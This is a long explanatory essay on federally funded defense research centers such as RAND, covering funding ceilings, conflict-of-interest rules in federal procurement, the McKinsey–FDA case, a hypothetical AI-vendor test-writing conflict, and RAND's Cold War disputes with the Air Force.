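Congress sets a blunter limit in its annual defense spending laws, the ceiling that dates from 1964. In the mid-1990s the ceiling was a dollar amount, and the research director considered the sponsors' requests when dividing it. In constant 1995 dollars, spending on the defense centers rose from almost $1.4 billion in fiscal year 1985 to about $1.7 billion in 1990, then fell to about $1.3 billion in 1995 as Congress cut funding. For many years afterward, Congress set the ceiling in staff-years of technical work. More recent laws have limited the cost of technical staff, with a smaller limit within that total for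 the study and analysis centers.

The ceiling exists because of complaints from industry and suspicion in Congress that the Pentagon used the centers to get around hiring limits and competition. It doesn't directly limit pressure from a sponsor, but it can make a center less dependent on any single office. If defense offices want more of a center's time than the ceiling allows, the center can lose one annoyed office and use the time to work for another.

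The ceiling also gives more power to whoever divides up the total. A center that loses part of its allocation cannot replace it with other defense work, however many offices want to hire it, while a commercial consulting firm that loses Air Force work can seek as much Navy work as the Navy's budget allows. The ceiling also lets Congress punish all the centers for the behavior of one. In 1994, Congress used a single appropriations act to lower the centers' funding, prohibit new defense centers and cap the pay of center executives.

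### What reviewers found in the 1990s

These limits led to the most thorough examination of the rules so far. In April 1995 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Pentagon still needed the centers for work that depended on their special relationship with the government. It thought any competent company could do some of their other work, and that the Pentagon should put that work out to bid. The task force also found "significant" mistrust of the way the Pentagon managed the centers. It recommended that an independent panel of respected outsiders review the centers and the Pentagon's oversight of them.

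The department mostly agreed. It set up the panel in late 1995 and ordered each sponsor to identify its center's "core" work and move the rest elsewhere. Sponsors found only about $43 million of non-core work, around 4 percent of the $1.2 billion planned for fiscal year 1996. When GAO compared the new statements of core work with the old descriptions of what each center did, it found little difference, and several restated the old list.

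The more likely explanation is that the definition was too loose to exclude much, though the centers may already have been doing the right work. Core work was whatever fit a center's mission and needed its special relationship with the sponsor. Lincoln Laboratory's mission was to do research and development "pertinent to national defense," which covers nearly anything the Pentagon might want. The people applying the definition had also assigned the work.

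GAO's August 1996 report dealt with objectivity more directly. It found that the department had issued little specific guidance on it because officials thought the risk of abuse was low. They reasoned that the operators were nonprofits or universities with no shareholders, and that the centers could neither manufacture hardware nor compete for service contracts. Those reasons are irrelevant to whether the Air Force can pressure RAND.

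The centers' safeguards varied because there was no common standard. MITRE's agreement with the Defense Department committed it in general terms to avoiding conflicts of interest. The parent of the Center for Naval Analyses required every employee to file a yearly conflict statement, and trustees and senior managers to list their outside ties and financial interests. Its employees could lose their jobs for failing to report a conflict.

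In fiscal year 1993, the defense centers' 141 trustees had ties to 447 companies. Fifty-one of those ties were to firms among the Pentagon's top 100 contractors. One trustee sat on the boards of two defense centers and had ties to four companies, including a major weapons maker. Congress had tried to deal with this in 1991 by barring trustees from also serving on a defense contractor's board unless their center had a conflict-of-interest policy that the Defense Department had approved. The department let each sponsor decide which policies were acceptable.

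In 1994 the Pentagon's inspector general checked whether the arrangement worked. Every operator had an approved policy, and every trustee had made the required disclosures. But at nine of the ten centers in question, the government's contracting officer did not personally know what outside ties the trustees had.

The reviewers disagreed most with the department over how carefully it assigned work. The inspector general examined 229 projects and found that the offices requesting them usually mentioned a center's unique expertise without explaining what was unique about it. About 30 percent said ease and speed had influenced their choice. The research director replied that the auditors had used extreme and unreasonable standards, and that speed and familiarity were among the main reasons for having the centers. He had a point, since the FAR lists quick response as a benefit of the relationship.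 But accepting speed and familiarity as reasons weakens the need test further, because a center that has worked for the same office for thirty years will be quicker and more familiar than a newcomer.

GAO also found that renewal reviews contained a lot of analysis but no formal surveys of what other suppliers could offer. A sponsor could therefore renew for another five years without finding out whether anyone else wanted the work. This hurts competition but may encourage candor. In 1988, GAO had warned that exposing the centers to market competition would fundamentally alter their special relationship with their sponsors.

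Almost all of these criticisms reflected the concerns of competitors or taxpayers. GAO's discussion of objectivity covered conflict-of-interest policies, the parent organizations' outside business and the trustees' company ties, but GAO did not test whether any center had changed a conclusion because its sponsor disliked it. The independent panel could in principle have examined this. GAO watched it meet in early 1996 and was impressed by the tough questions it asked both the department and the centers. But the panel only advised the department, which could ignore its advice.

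### The 2026 review and the new measures

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a 90-day study of the department's entire research system. Joseph Jewell, the assistant secretary who oversees the military laboratories, FFRDCs and university affiliated centers, led the study. His team collected more than 200 submissions and visited 30 sites, including 30 percent of the FFRDCs, which would be three of the ten defense centers. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank, convened an independent panel of experts to contribute. These details come from DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise*.

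The resulting *Defense Research Enterprise Review* found no case for consolidating or eliminating the department's research institutions and advised fixing "how authority, money, and decisions flow" around them. Researchers had reason to fear that it would recommend closures. Over the previous year, the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had frozen spending and canceled contracts and grants across federal science.

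Its 14 recommendations fall into three groups: infrastructure, workforce and efficiency. The top one is for Congress to create a protected construction fund of just under $5 billion over five years, so that the services cannot spend laboratory money on barracks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon review asks Congress to fence off $5B over 5 years*. The second would raise the limit for small construction projects from $9 million to $20 million. These problems mainly affect government laboratories on military bases and matter much less to a study center such as Project AIR FORCE, which works in RAND's offices.

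The findings on staff may matter more to the centers. The military's main in-house laboratories lost about 14 percent of their workforce to hiring freezes and a resignation program, and the review called much of the loss "indiscriminate." The FAR requires the government to have enough expertise to evaluate an FFRDC's work. Each scientist who leaves makes that a little harder and the agency more reliant on outside advisers. A center might gain influence over its sponsor this way, but the sponsor would have fewer people who could recognize a good study with an unpopular conclusion.

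In October 2026 the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began to act on Recommendation 14, according to a press release republished by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. It will develop measures of performance and effectiveness for its own laboratories, the FFRDCs and the university affiliated centers, beginning with a limited pilot. Until now it has counted activity and tracked how quickly organizations spend their money, which is useful for financial oversight but a poor guide to results, according to the review. Each type of institution will have its own measures, which auditors should be able to verify, and senior officials will use them to allocate resources.

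Better measures could help a center defend itself, because evidence that others can verify is harder to dismiss than one general's opinion. The department also wants to track results over long periods, which should make a single unpopular report count for less. But it is hard to decide what counts as a result. The framework is supposed to assess whether research "achieves mission-relevant results." A systems engineering center can reasonably cite a working satellite, but a study center that persuades the Air Force not to buy a bomber has no comparable product to show. The officers who wanted the bomber may also be the people who score the center's work.

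## Conflict-of-interest rules for firms that both advise and sell

Unlike FFRDCs, most companies that advise the government never promised to stay out of manufacturing or turn away commercial clients. Under the FAR, they can both advise an agency and sell to it unless an official finds that the two roles conflict on a particular contract.

The general rules are in the FAR's *Subpart 9.5*. They apply to companies and nonprofits, including nonprofits created mainly with government money, so a charter like Aerospace's doesn't exempt an organization from them.

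### Three kinds of conflict

Lawyers usually sort these conflicts into biased ground rules, impaired objectivity and unequal access to information. Subpart 9.5 covers all three without using those names. The Defense Department, drafting its own conflict rules in 2010, traced the categories to a 1995 decision by GAO, which audits agencies and also rules on complaints from losing bidders.

Biased ground rules arise when a firm helps write the requirements for a purchase and then competes for the contract. In one of the FAR's examples, an agency hires a company to define performance requirements for a rocket fuel. The agency will use those requirements to choose a supplier, so the company is barred from the fuel contract. Even an honest company can bias the requirements, because engineers tend to describe the product they know best, which is usually their employer's.

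A firm has impaired objectivity when it must judge something in which it has a stake. The obvious case is a company that scores bids for an agency when one of the bids is its own or a competitor's. The FAR forbids this "without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity," but it doesn't list the safeguards.

Unequal access means that a firm's government work has given it information that other bidders lack. Suppose an agency hires a company to study the use of lasers in communications, and laser research firms give the company their private data for the study. The company must sign agreements with those firms to protect the data, and it may not use the data to sell lasers to the government. The contracting officer, who signs contracts for the agency, must get copies of the agreements.

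The strictest rule applies to systems engineering and technical direction, the job Space Technology Laboratories did for the Air Force. A company that does this work without overall responsibility for building the system may not supply the system or its major parts, or be a subcontractor or consultant to a company that supplies them. The ban covers only that system, so a company that directs the engineering of a submarine's power plant can still sell the submarine's navigation equipment.

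The rules also make a large exception for developers. A company that develops new electronic equipment may write the specification for it and then supply it. The FAR's reasoning is that agencies normally choose the most advanced firms for development work, and that the head start these firms get is unavoidable. The exception is sensible, since few companies would develop anything for the government if doing so disqualified them from selling it. But it makes the rules weakest for new technologies that only a few companies understand, where agencies most need outside advice.

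### Who looks for the conflict, and what happens next

The contracting officer has to spot potential conflicts as early as possible, with help from lawyers and technical specialists. If one looks significant, the officer sends a written analysis to the chief of the contracting office before inviting bids. It recommends a remedy and includes draft language for the invitation. The officer must then "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" the conflict before awarding the contract. The FAR doesn't define these verbs separately, but they correspond roughly to three approaches:

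- Avoidance means arranging the purchase so that the conflict does not arise. An agency can exclude the conflicted firm, or get advice from several firms instead of one.
- Neutralization usually means restricting which later contracts the firm may win. The restriction must end on a stated date or at an identifiable event, such as the award of the first production contract.
- Mitigation leaves the conflict in place but reduces the harm, for example by giving the sensitive task to another company.

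If the conflict cannot be avoided or mitigated, the contracting officer may refuse to award the contract, after telling the firm why and letting it respond. Alternatively, the agency head or a senior designee may waive the rule if applying it would be against the government's interest. The waiver request must be in writing and describe the extent of the conflict. This standard gives the agency a lot of discretion, because an agency that badly wants a particular contractor can usually find a government interest in hiring it.

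The procedure favors making the award. The officer must give the contract to the apparent winner unless there is a conflict that cannot be avoided or mitigated. Under the FAR, officers should also avoid unnecessary delay and paperwork, and they need to document their judgment only when a substantive question comes up. An officer who sees no conflict therefore leaves no explanation for a later auditor to check.

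Officers also have limited information. The FAR directs them to look first in government files and other readily available sources, such as trade journals and credit reports. These will show that a company makes radars, but not who a consulting firm's confidential clients are.

### Why a firewall does not restore objectivity

Companies with a conflict of interest often offer to set up a firewall, an internal barrier that keeps one group of employees from sharing information with another. A firewall that holds can fix unequal access to information, because the people preparing a bid never see the restricted data and so gain no advantage from it.

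An evaluator has impaired objectivity when its own interests could bias its judgment, even if no information leaks. In the 1995 GAO decision *Aetna Government Health Plans*, the Defense Department was choosing a company to run health care for military families. A consulting firm that helped evaluate the bids had the same corporate parent as a subcontractor on the winning team. GAO upheld the protest, reasoning that a barrier between the two affiliates did little about the evaluator's possible bias. The consultants did not need to talk to their sister company to know that their parent would profit if it won.

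TRW had the same difficulty in 1958, when it gave its missile advisers a separate board. A firewall also does little against biased ground rules. If a company's advisers write requirements that suit its product, its sales staff can read them in the public invitation to bid. For both conflicts, the reliable remedy is to have another organization do the advising or the selling.

### The 2009 weapons reform and the sale of TASC

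By the 2000s, mergers had put many advisory firms under the same owners as weapons manufacturers. Congress responded with the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009, which directed the Defense Department to write tighter conflict-of-interest rules for its largest weapons programs. A company that provided systems engineering and technical assistance on such a program could not also build the weapon as a prime contractor or major subcontractor, and neither could its affiliates. The department also had to get its engineering advice on these programs from FFRDCs or other sources independent of the prime contractor.

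The act allowed limited exceptions so that the department could keep access to highly qualified advisers. But it was much closer to the separation the Air Force had imposed in 1960 than to the case-by-case approach of Subpart 9.5. An affiliate's bid was now a problem even if no one could show that the advice had been biased.

Northrop Grumman built aircraft and ships and also owned the advisory firm TASC. In November 2009, before the detailed rules were issued, it agreed to sell TASC to two investment firms, General Atlantic and Kohlberg Kravis Roberts, for $1.65 billion. Northrop cited the new conflict standards as a reason for the sale. Its decision to give up a large business is stronger evidence that the standards mattered than mitigation plans would be.

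The sale removed the weapons builder from TASC's ownership, but TASC remained a for-profit company and, like Aerospace, still depended on its government customers.

The department's first draft of the new rules would have replaced Subpart 9.5 for defense contracts generally. The department said it would narrow its rules to matters specific to major weapons programs once the government-wide rules were revised. Its final rule of December 2010 covered only those programs, although the government-wide revision had not yet happened.

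### McKinsey and the clients nobody disclosed

McKinsey's consulting work for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows the risk when an agency doesn't know who else its adviser works for. McKinsey advised the FDA, which regulates prescription drugs, while also advising opioid manufacturers, including Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. *The Firm and the FDA*, a House Oversight Committee staff report from April 2022, found that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked for both the FDA and opioid makers on related subjects, some of them at the same time. The FDA had paid McKinsey more than $140 million since 2008.

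The staff report found that McKinsey had not disclosed the conflict to the FDA. McKinsey replied that it had helped the FDA with organization and administration and had never advised it on regulatory policy or particular drugs. That defense deserves some weight, because helping an agency reorganize an office is different from helping it approve a drug. But it was up to the FDA to decide whether the two jobs were far enough apart, and it could not do so without knowing about the second one.

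In December 2024 McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to settle federal criminal and civil investigations of its work for Purdue. The civil settlement also covered allegations that McKinsey had failed to tell the FDA, another client, about conflicts of interest from working for both.

The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman, in *Organizational Conflicts of Interest*, argued that the affair exposed "critical gaps" in the law. The biggest gap was probably in disclosure, since Subpart 9.5 already had an example similar to this case, in which an agency that regulates an industry hires a contractor to help process license applications. Under the FAR, the contractor should not consult for any of the applicants during that work or for a reasonable period afterwards. An officer who did not know about the Purdue contracts had no reason to apply the example.

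### The 2022 law and the unfinished rule

In December 2022 Congress passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, which ordered the FAR Council to define the three kinds of conflict, supply better examples and write standard contract clauses. One required example, which closely resembles the McKinsey case, is a contractor whose employees advise a regulatory agency while also working for a company that the agency regulates.

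The council published its proposal, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), in the Federal Register in January 2025. Contracting officers currently have to write their own conflict clauses or use ones their agency has drafted. The proposal would require bidders on work with a potential conflict to disclose all relevant information about the conflict. The officer could name types of clients or industry relationships that bidders must report. Contractors would also have to report conflicts that arose or came to light after the award.

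The proposal in the Federal Register is also more lenient than existing case law, which requires an officer to determine that a conflict has been adequately mitigated. Under the proposal, the officer could simply accept the risk of impaired objectivity if it were low, manageable and outweighed by the benefit of hiring the firm. Officers could not accept an unfair competitive advantage in this way.

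The distinction makes some sense because unfair competition harms rival bidders, while bad advice harms the government, which can perhaps choose to accept that risk. The argument is much weaker when other people bear the consequences. If biased advice weakened the FDA's oversight of opioids, the harm would fall mostly on patients, who have no part in deciding what risk is acceptable.

The council has not finished the rule. An earlier attempt to rewrite the conflict rules, proposed in 2011, sat for ten years before the agencies withdrew it. The present proposal then ran into the rewrite of the whole FAR:

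- In August 2025 the council released its replacement for Part 9, which contains the conflict rules. A marked-up comparison, Schwabe's *Part 9—Contractor Qualifications* (2025), shows every section of Subpart 9.5 still in place.
- The January 2025 proposal would have moved the rules to Part 3, on business ethics. The council's replacement for Part 3 did not include them, according to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted that official guidance promised to deal with them later.
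- The formal proposal for Part 9, published on September 18, 2026, made no substantive change to the conflict rules either, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

Almost four years after Congress acted, contractors still work under the old approach. The council's last group of proposals is expected before the end of the year, according to *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026). The council could include the new conflict rules in that group or finish them separately.

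### An AI company writes the test

Suppose a defense office plans to buy a language model for its analysts and hires an AI company to help write the test criteria. The criteria might cover accuracy on long documents, resistance to malicious instructions and how often the model should refuse a request. Six months later the office invites bids, and the company offers its own model.

This is a problem of biased ground rules, and the contracting officer should have dealt with it before signing the advisory contract. In the closest example in *Subpart 9.5*, a company prepares data system specifications and performance criteria for a computer hardware purchase, and the FAR excludes it from the first purchase that follows. By analogy, the officer would bar the AI company from the first competition that used its criteria. Knowing this in advance, the company could decide whether the advisory fee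 was worth losing the sale. Many AI companies would presumably decline the advisory job, as most manufacturers did in the 1950s when the Air Force needed someone to integrate SAGE.

The company might still be able to bid if it is the only possible supplier, if it took part in the development and design work, or if more than one contractor helped prepare the work statement, which describes what the agency wants to buy. The last of these exceptions seems badly suited to AI. If the agency consulted three leading labs, each would probably object to criteria that favored one of the others, but none would have much reason to suggest a test that all three of their models fail.

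If the office also asked the company to run the tests, the company would be judging its own model and its competitors' models. Moving the testers to a separate building would not solve this, for the reason GAO gave in *Aetna*. Government staff or an organization with no model to sell, such as an FFRDC, should score the tests. If the company had only seen rivals' confidential test results while advising the office, signed agreements and a firewall might be enough.

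The January 2025 proposal would exempt purchases of commercial products, but not commercial services, from its new clauses. Advice on test criteria is a service, so the officer could still use the advisory contract to restrict the company's later bids. But if the office bought the model as a commercial product, the bidders would not have to make the new disclosures.

The Pentagon can also avoid the FAR by using an "other transaction," a flexible agreement often used for prototypes. Its $200 million agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 was one. An office could write the same restrictions into such an agreement, but Subpart 9.5 would not require it to.

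### When the customer is the source of the bias

Now suppose the company has no model to sell. Its engineers recommend a demanding test, but the office wants an easy one because it has promised commanders a working system by spring. The engineers know that a difficult adviser may not get another contract, so their judgment is at risk even though no manufacturer or rival bidder is involved.

The rules were written to protect the government from biased contractors, not to protect a contractor's judgment from government pressure. The proposed definition of impaired objectivity includes any "incentive to provide other than impartial advice to the Government," which could be read to cover a firm's wish to keep its customer happy. But the proposal's examples concern a firm's relationships with other organizations, and the official who would have to find the conflict works for the agency applying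 the pressure.

The usual remedies would not help the engineers much either. Barring their company from other contracts or making it drop private clients would leave it more dependent on the office. A firewall cannot separate an adviser from the customer who reads the advice. The agency can request a waiver of rules that hinder its work, but the company has no procedure under Subpart 9.5 for reporting that the agency wants a different answer.

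## What happened when RAND told the Air Force what it did not want to hear

RAND's first contract promised the Air Force "independent objective analyses" (Hounshell, 1997, *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*). Disputes with senior officers tested that independence several times over the next fifteen years, when RAND's researchers reached conclusions the officers disliked, or turned down work the officers wanted done.

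### Paxson's cheap bombers

In the late 1940s RAND's mathematicians hoped to build a complete science of warfare. They used systems analysis, which compares whole combinations of weapons, bases and tactics by cost and result instead of judging one aircraft at a time. Edwin Paxson led the first large study of this kind. His team worked through more than 400,000 combinations to find which bombers and bombs would do the most damage to the Soviet Union for the least money. They finished in the tense period after the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb years earlier than anyone in the American military had predicted.

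Paxson's answer was a huge fleet of inexpensive, mass-produced bombers, much like those of the Second World War. Almost all the officers who read the study were pilots, and they hated it. They had wanted RAND to recommend an aircraft that would fly far better than anything they had. The Air Force went ahead with the B-52, a large jet bomber, and did not punish RAND, which kept growing.

The pilots were defending their own tastes, but they were also right to reject the study. Paxson had assumed that the war would be a single strike, and he had ignored how little bomb material the United States had. Sending many cheap planes and accepting heavy losses may save money, but every bomber shot down on the way to its target also loses a scarce bomb. Hounshell calls the study a debacle, and it shows that a sponsor can dislike a finding because the finding is wrong.

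RAND reacted by reviewing its methods. When a second sweeping study, on air defense, also failed in 1951, RAND gave up on a general theory of air warfare and turned to narrower problems, including where to base the Air Force's bombers. Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics department, called this approach "suboptimization."

### Wohlstetter's bomber bases

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help choose sites for new bases overseas. Its first jet bombers had a short range, so it had to station many near the Soviet Union for them to reach their targets. Air Force planners assumed that they would have enough warning of a Soviet attack to launch their own bombers first. They expected RAND to recommend bases that would make such a strike as effective as possible.

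Albert Wohlstetter's team decided that this was the wrong question, because bases close to Soviet targets were also close to Soviet bombers, which might destroy the American force on the ground with little or no warning. It asked instead how many bombers could survive a surprise attack and strike back. In report R-266, finished in 1954, the team advised the Air Force to keep its bombers farther away, preferably in the United States, and to refuel them on the way. It also wanted the Air Force to protect the essential facilities at its bases against atomic attack.

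RAND analyst Carl Builder wrote in RAND's *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996) that many in the Air Force disliked the proposal, which meant abandoning or fortifying a large number of overseas bases, and that the researchers made themselves more unpopular by pressing their case aggressively. The proposal was most awkward for Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers, because it implied that the command could lose most of them before they took off.

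General Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command, knew RAND well. In 1946, as the Air Force's first head of research and development, he had given RAND three weeks to produce its first report, on the feasibility of a satellite. His command was still not a friendly audience. Wohlstetter's team went past the command and took its argument to the Air Force staff in Washington, which accepted much of it. But the Office of Technology Assessment describes RAND's relationship with the command as troubled through the late 1950s and early 1960s.

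Hounshell thinks the basing study may have affected Air Force policy more than any other RAND systems study before 1962. The idea that a nuclear force must be able to survive a first strike became central to deterrence. In *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, Vick and Ashby (2021) list the study among RAND's most important contributions to air base defense. They say RAND sometimes saw threats to the bases well before its sponsors did and was "not entirely bound by them." They wrote this for RAND, so they are not neutral, but the basing study supports their claim.

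The study is not a typical case, though. Historians have written about it so often that Hounshell thinks they have distorted the picture of RAND, which did much other work. The study shows that RAND could win an argument with the Air Force's most powerful command, but one case can't show how often it did.

### The proposals RAND would not judge

While Wohlstetter's team was at work, the Air Force was also unhappy that RAND would not help it decide which manufacturers' proposals were good enough to build. RAND refused to take part in any analysis that could lead to a contract for an industrial firm. A 1952 Air Force study complained that RAND was isolating itself from the real development of weapons.

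RAND's reason was that judging companies' proposals would compromise its unbiased position, which it had left Douglas four years earlier to secure. This isn't entirely convincing, since the Office of Technology Assessment points out that Aerospace and MITRE later did such evaluations regularly. RAND may have had a better reason that it did not give. An adviser that helps choose among companies makes enemies of those that lose, and it soon has a stake in showing that its choices were good.

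After RAND's refusal, the Air Force hired Ramo-Wooldridge in 1954 to direct the missile program. It had already turned elsewhere for air defense research, after deciding that the work RAND was willing to do would not meet its needs or its schedule. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up Lincoln Laboratory for that job. RAND kept its distance from contract awards, but it became less important in missile development, where it had been an early leader.

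### A book about surrender

In 1958 RAND got into trouble over a study of surrender, a subject its sponsor had not complained about. *Strategic Surrender*, a book by the RAND sociologist Paul Kecskemeti, compared the surrenders of France, Italy, Germany and Japan in the Second World War to explain why defeated countries stop fighting and what terms they can get. Kecskemeti argued that a losing side usually still has something to bargain with, because it can inflict more losses on the winner by fighting on. He therefore criticized the Allies' demand for unconditional surrender.

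The uproar came from press reports in August 1958, not from that argument. The reports gave the impression that the government was paying for research into how the United States might surrender. The Senate voted 88 to 2 to forbid federal money for any such study, and Congress wrote the ban into an appropriations act.

Kecskemeti's book was already out and concerned other countries' surrenders, so the ban did not stop his work. But it may well have discouraged researchers from studying related subjects, such as how to end a nuclear war on bad terms. It also showed that a good relationship with the Air Force was little help to RAND when the people who controlled the Air Force's budget were angry about a newspaper report.

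Frank Stanton, the president of the broadcaster CBS, became RAND's chairman in the 1960s. In an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006), he recalled wanting enough money in the bank to run RAND for a full year in case it "offended the Congress or the Air Force" and lost its funding. He thought a group of very bright people would inevitably offend some part of the government. He planned to build the reserve by asking the Pentagon for a little extra on each job.

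### The B-70 and the cut of 1961

The Air Force wanted the B-70, a bomber designed to fly at three times the speed of sound, to replace the B-52. But ballistic missiles could do much of the same work, which raised the question of whether a new bomber was worth the money.

RAND had helped create that problem. In February 1954 Bruno Augenstein, a RAND researcher with access to secret data on the hydrogen bomb, concluded that the new weapon would be small enough to fit on a long-range missile and so powerful that the missile's poor accuracy would matter much less.

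RAND declined to support the Air Force's case for the B-70, which particularly annoyed some officers, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The timing made it worse. In December 1959 the Defense Department had cut the program to two prototypes without combat equipment, and in March 1961 the new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, asked for a comparison of the cost and effectiveness of a B-70 force with the alternatives. The Air Force answered in less than two weeks with *Project No. 13 (Comparison of Proposed B-70 Force With Alternatives)* (1961). It had to defend its favorite aircraft without RAND's support, using the kind of analysis that RAND had taught the Pentagon to expect.

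In 1961 RAND's budget was initially cut in half, to $7 million, but the money was back in the Defense Department's budget request by the time it went to Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment, which reports this, does not say who restored the money or why.

Someone above the Air Force must have made the decision, or at least approved it, since the Secretary's office put the department's budget together. Charles Hitch is an obvious candidate. Soon after taking office in 1961, McNamara had made him comptroller, the official in charge of the Pentagon's budget, and he had hired several other RAND researchers. These men had good reasons to protect RAND, since they knew its work and were using its methods to question the military services' requests.

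But if "1961" means the fiscal year, Eisenhower's officials sent that budget to Congress in January 1960, a year before Hitch arrived. His involvement is therefore only a reasonable guess. The motive is also uncertain. An official might have restored the money to defend candid advice, to keep a useful ally against the Air Force, or to avoid wrecking work already under way.

RAND's view of the B-70 prevailed, and the Air Force never got its fleet. In early 1963 LeMay, by then the Air Force's chief of staff, asked Congress to restore some $300 million for a reconnaissance and strike version of the plane. He and McNamara had been "at loggerheads" over it, according to *Realizing the Dream of Flight*, a collection of biographical essays. But two successive administrations had doubts about the bomber, and they would probably have stopped it whatever RAND said.

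### The Army and Ellis Johnson

The Army had its own study center, the Operations Research Office, which Johns Hopkins University had run since 1948. Its director, Ellis Johnson, thought the Korean War was an excellent laboratory for his field. He led a team of four into the battle area, and within a few months the office had 40 analysts there. They tried to inspect every destroyed enemy tank to find out what had knocked it out. They also persuaded the Air Force to use its B-29 bombers at night against targets near the battlefield. One researcher was shot down behind enemy lines and had to be rescued.

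This was useful work, but the Army and the office had never agreed on what the office was for. Many of the office's researchers wanted to explore every aspect of war and its long-term implications, while the Army mainly wanted help with logistics and supply. The Office of Technology Assessment traces their bad relationship to this disagreement and does not blame any single report for the break.

By 1961 the Army wanted Johnson gone. Johns Hopkins refused to remove him, so the Army and the university agreed to end the contract. The Army then set up the Research Analysis Corporation (RAC). A senior member of the old staff joked that the initials stood for "Relax and Cooperate." On September 1, 1961, the Army gave RAC the old office's research program, staff, equipment and leases. The employees kept their salaries and terms of employment. Some resigned, but the organization could still do its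 work.

Johns Hopkins defended its director but could not keep the office for him, because the Army controlled the contract. Most of the researchers moved with their jobs, so the Army was able to dismiss him without losing the organization he had built.

Even if the researchers did relax and cooperate, the Army told RAC after about a decade that it would no longer support the organization as a federally funded research center. RAC sold itself to a private company, and in January 1973 the Army opened its own analysis agency to replace it. The Office of Technology Assessment took this to mean that the Army no longer cared whether its advisers were independent.

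### Why RAND survived

RAND had supporters at the top of the Air Force. In another part of his oral history for Columbia University Libraries, Stanton said that the Air Force's most senior people occasionally met with RAND's board. He thought nobody would have acted on RAND's work without attention at that level. These contacts help explain how the basing study overcame resistance from Strategic Air Command. They don't explain what happened in 1961 as well, because the B-70 was a priority for the same senior officers.

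Support from civilian allies better explains what happened in 1961, since officials above the Air Force restored the money. But the Air Force had thought of RAND as a client thinks of its lawyer, and it resented RAND's growing work for the Secretary of Defense, who often opposed the Air Force in budget disputes. Any help RAND received from the Secretary's office would have given the Air Force a reason to distrust it later.

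Long-term funding mattered too. RAND had a broad, continuing contract, so it could try again with Wohlstetter after Paxson produced a study the pilots hated. But long-term funding cannot be the whole explanation, because the Army ended its contract with Johns Hopkins after thirteen years.

The best evidence for RAND's bargaining power is an account of an April 1962 confrontation that Hounshell found in LeMay's papers. Congress was pressing the Air Force to spend less on defense consultants, and Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert tried to rein in RAND. Franklin Collbohm, RAND's president, replied that the Air Force could either give RAND what it wanted or close it down immediately. Zuckert's deputy, Max Golden, listened for over an hour and then accepted the old terms, reporting that he had done so "with a gun at our head."

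Golden's irritation makes the memo more credible, because he had no wish to flatter RAND. The memo shows that about a year after the budget cut, the Air Force still thought losing RAND would be worse than giving in to it. The threat worked only because the Air Force believed it. Johnson had no such leverage with the Army, which was prepared to break up his office and could turn to many other suppliers. In fiscal year 1962, Army agencies sponsored 50 operations research studies by 20 outside contractors and had at least 20 small analysis groups of their own.

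RAND's reputation outside the Air Force made it harder to close. By the time Collbohm announced his retirement, Time's *Top Hand at Rand* was calling the "Rand way of thinking" a major influence throughout the government. An Air Force secretary who shut RAND down would have had to explain himself to the White House and Congress.

The Air Force probably tolerated unwelcome advice mainly because RAND's work usually served its interests, even when it offended particular officers. The satellite report that RAND rushed out for LeMay came in two days before a rival Navy study and helped the Air Force claim a role in space. RAND's missile research helped the Air Force take charge of long-range missiles. Even the basing study gave the Air Force a case for buying more long-range bombers and refueling tankers. Wohlstetter wanted Strategic Air Command to change its plans, but he did not suggest that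 the country needed a smaller Air Force.

The B-70 dispute, which led to the budget cut, went further because RAND would not help the Air Force get an aircraft it badly wanted. None of these disputes came close to showing what would have happened if RAND had concluded that the Navy's submarines should take over the nuclear mission.

The Air Force never shut RAND down, but it came to buy much less from it. In 1963, when RAND's staff peaked at about 1,100, perhaps 900 of them worked on Air Force projects. Ten years later, only about 400 of roughly 1,000 did. RAND's move to other clients and the Air Force's dissatisfaction both contributed to the decline, and the leak of the Pentagon Papers in 1971 may have too.

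### Was RAND becoming a captive?

Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist who became famous for arguing that a country could survive a nuclear war and in some sense win it, thought RAND had already given up too much independence. In 1961 he left to found the Hudson Institute. He said RAND was losing its vitality and becoming a captive of its client. He said it had become the "loyal opposition" and called himself the "disloyal opposition."

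Kahn had an obvious reason to say this, since he was starting a rival, the Hudson Institute, which itself spent part of the 1960s as a federal research center. The charge also fits badly with the events of 1961 and 1962, when the Air Force found RAND hard to control. But Kahn had worked at RAND. His 1958 paper "Why shelters?" urged the Air Force to protect its missile silos and bomber hangars against attack. In the preface, he implied that one of RAND's managers was unhappy about the paper's distribution outside the Air Force. Another colleague thought the paper "undesirable" on the whole.

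A center can also agree with its sponsor without any pressure. Asterisk's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* quotes the historian Alex Abella, who wrote that RAND had no need to test recruits for correct opinions. The people who joined already saw the Cold War as a struggle to the death with the Soviet Union. They could argue fiercely with generals about how to fight a nuclear war while sharing their assumptions about the enemy. If this limited RAND's independence, the cause was whom it recruited, and a more generous contract would not have fixed it.

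RAND's own account is more positive. Builder wrote in RAND's anniversary volume that radical ideas had "tested but never broken" the relationship with the Air Force. His later examples suggest that the Air Force usually did not act on unwelcome ideas. In the 1970s, RAND researchers promoted aircraft without pilots, an idea that did not appeal to the pilots who ran the Air Force. In the 1980s, other RAND researchers suggested that precise conventional weapons could replace nuclear ones against many strategic targets. Strategic Air Command repeatedly rebuffed them, although one of its former commanders later admitted he had been wrong.

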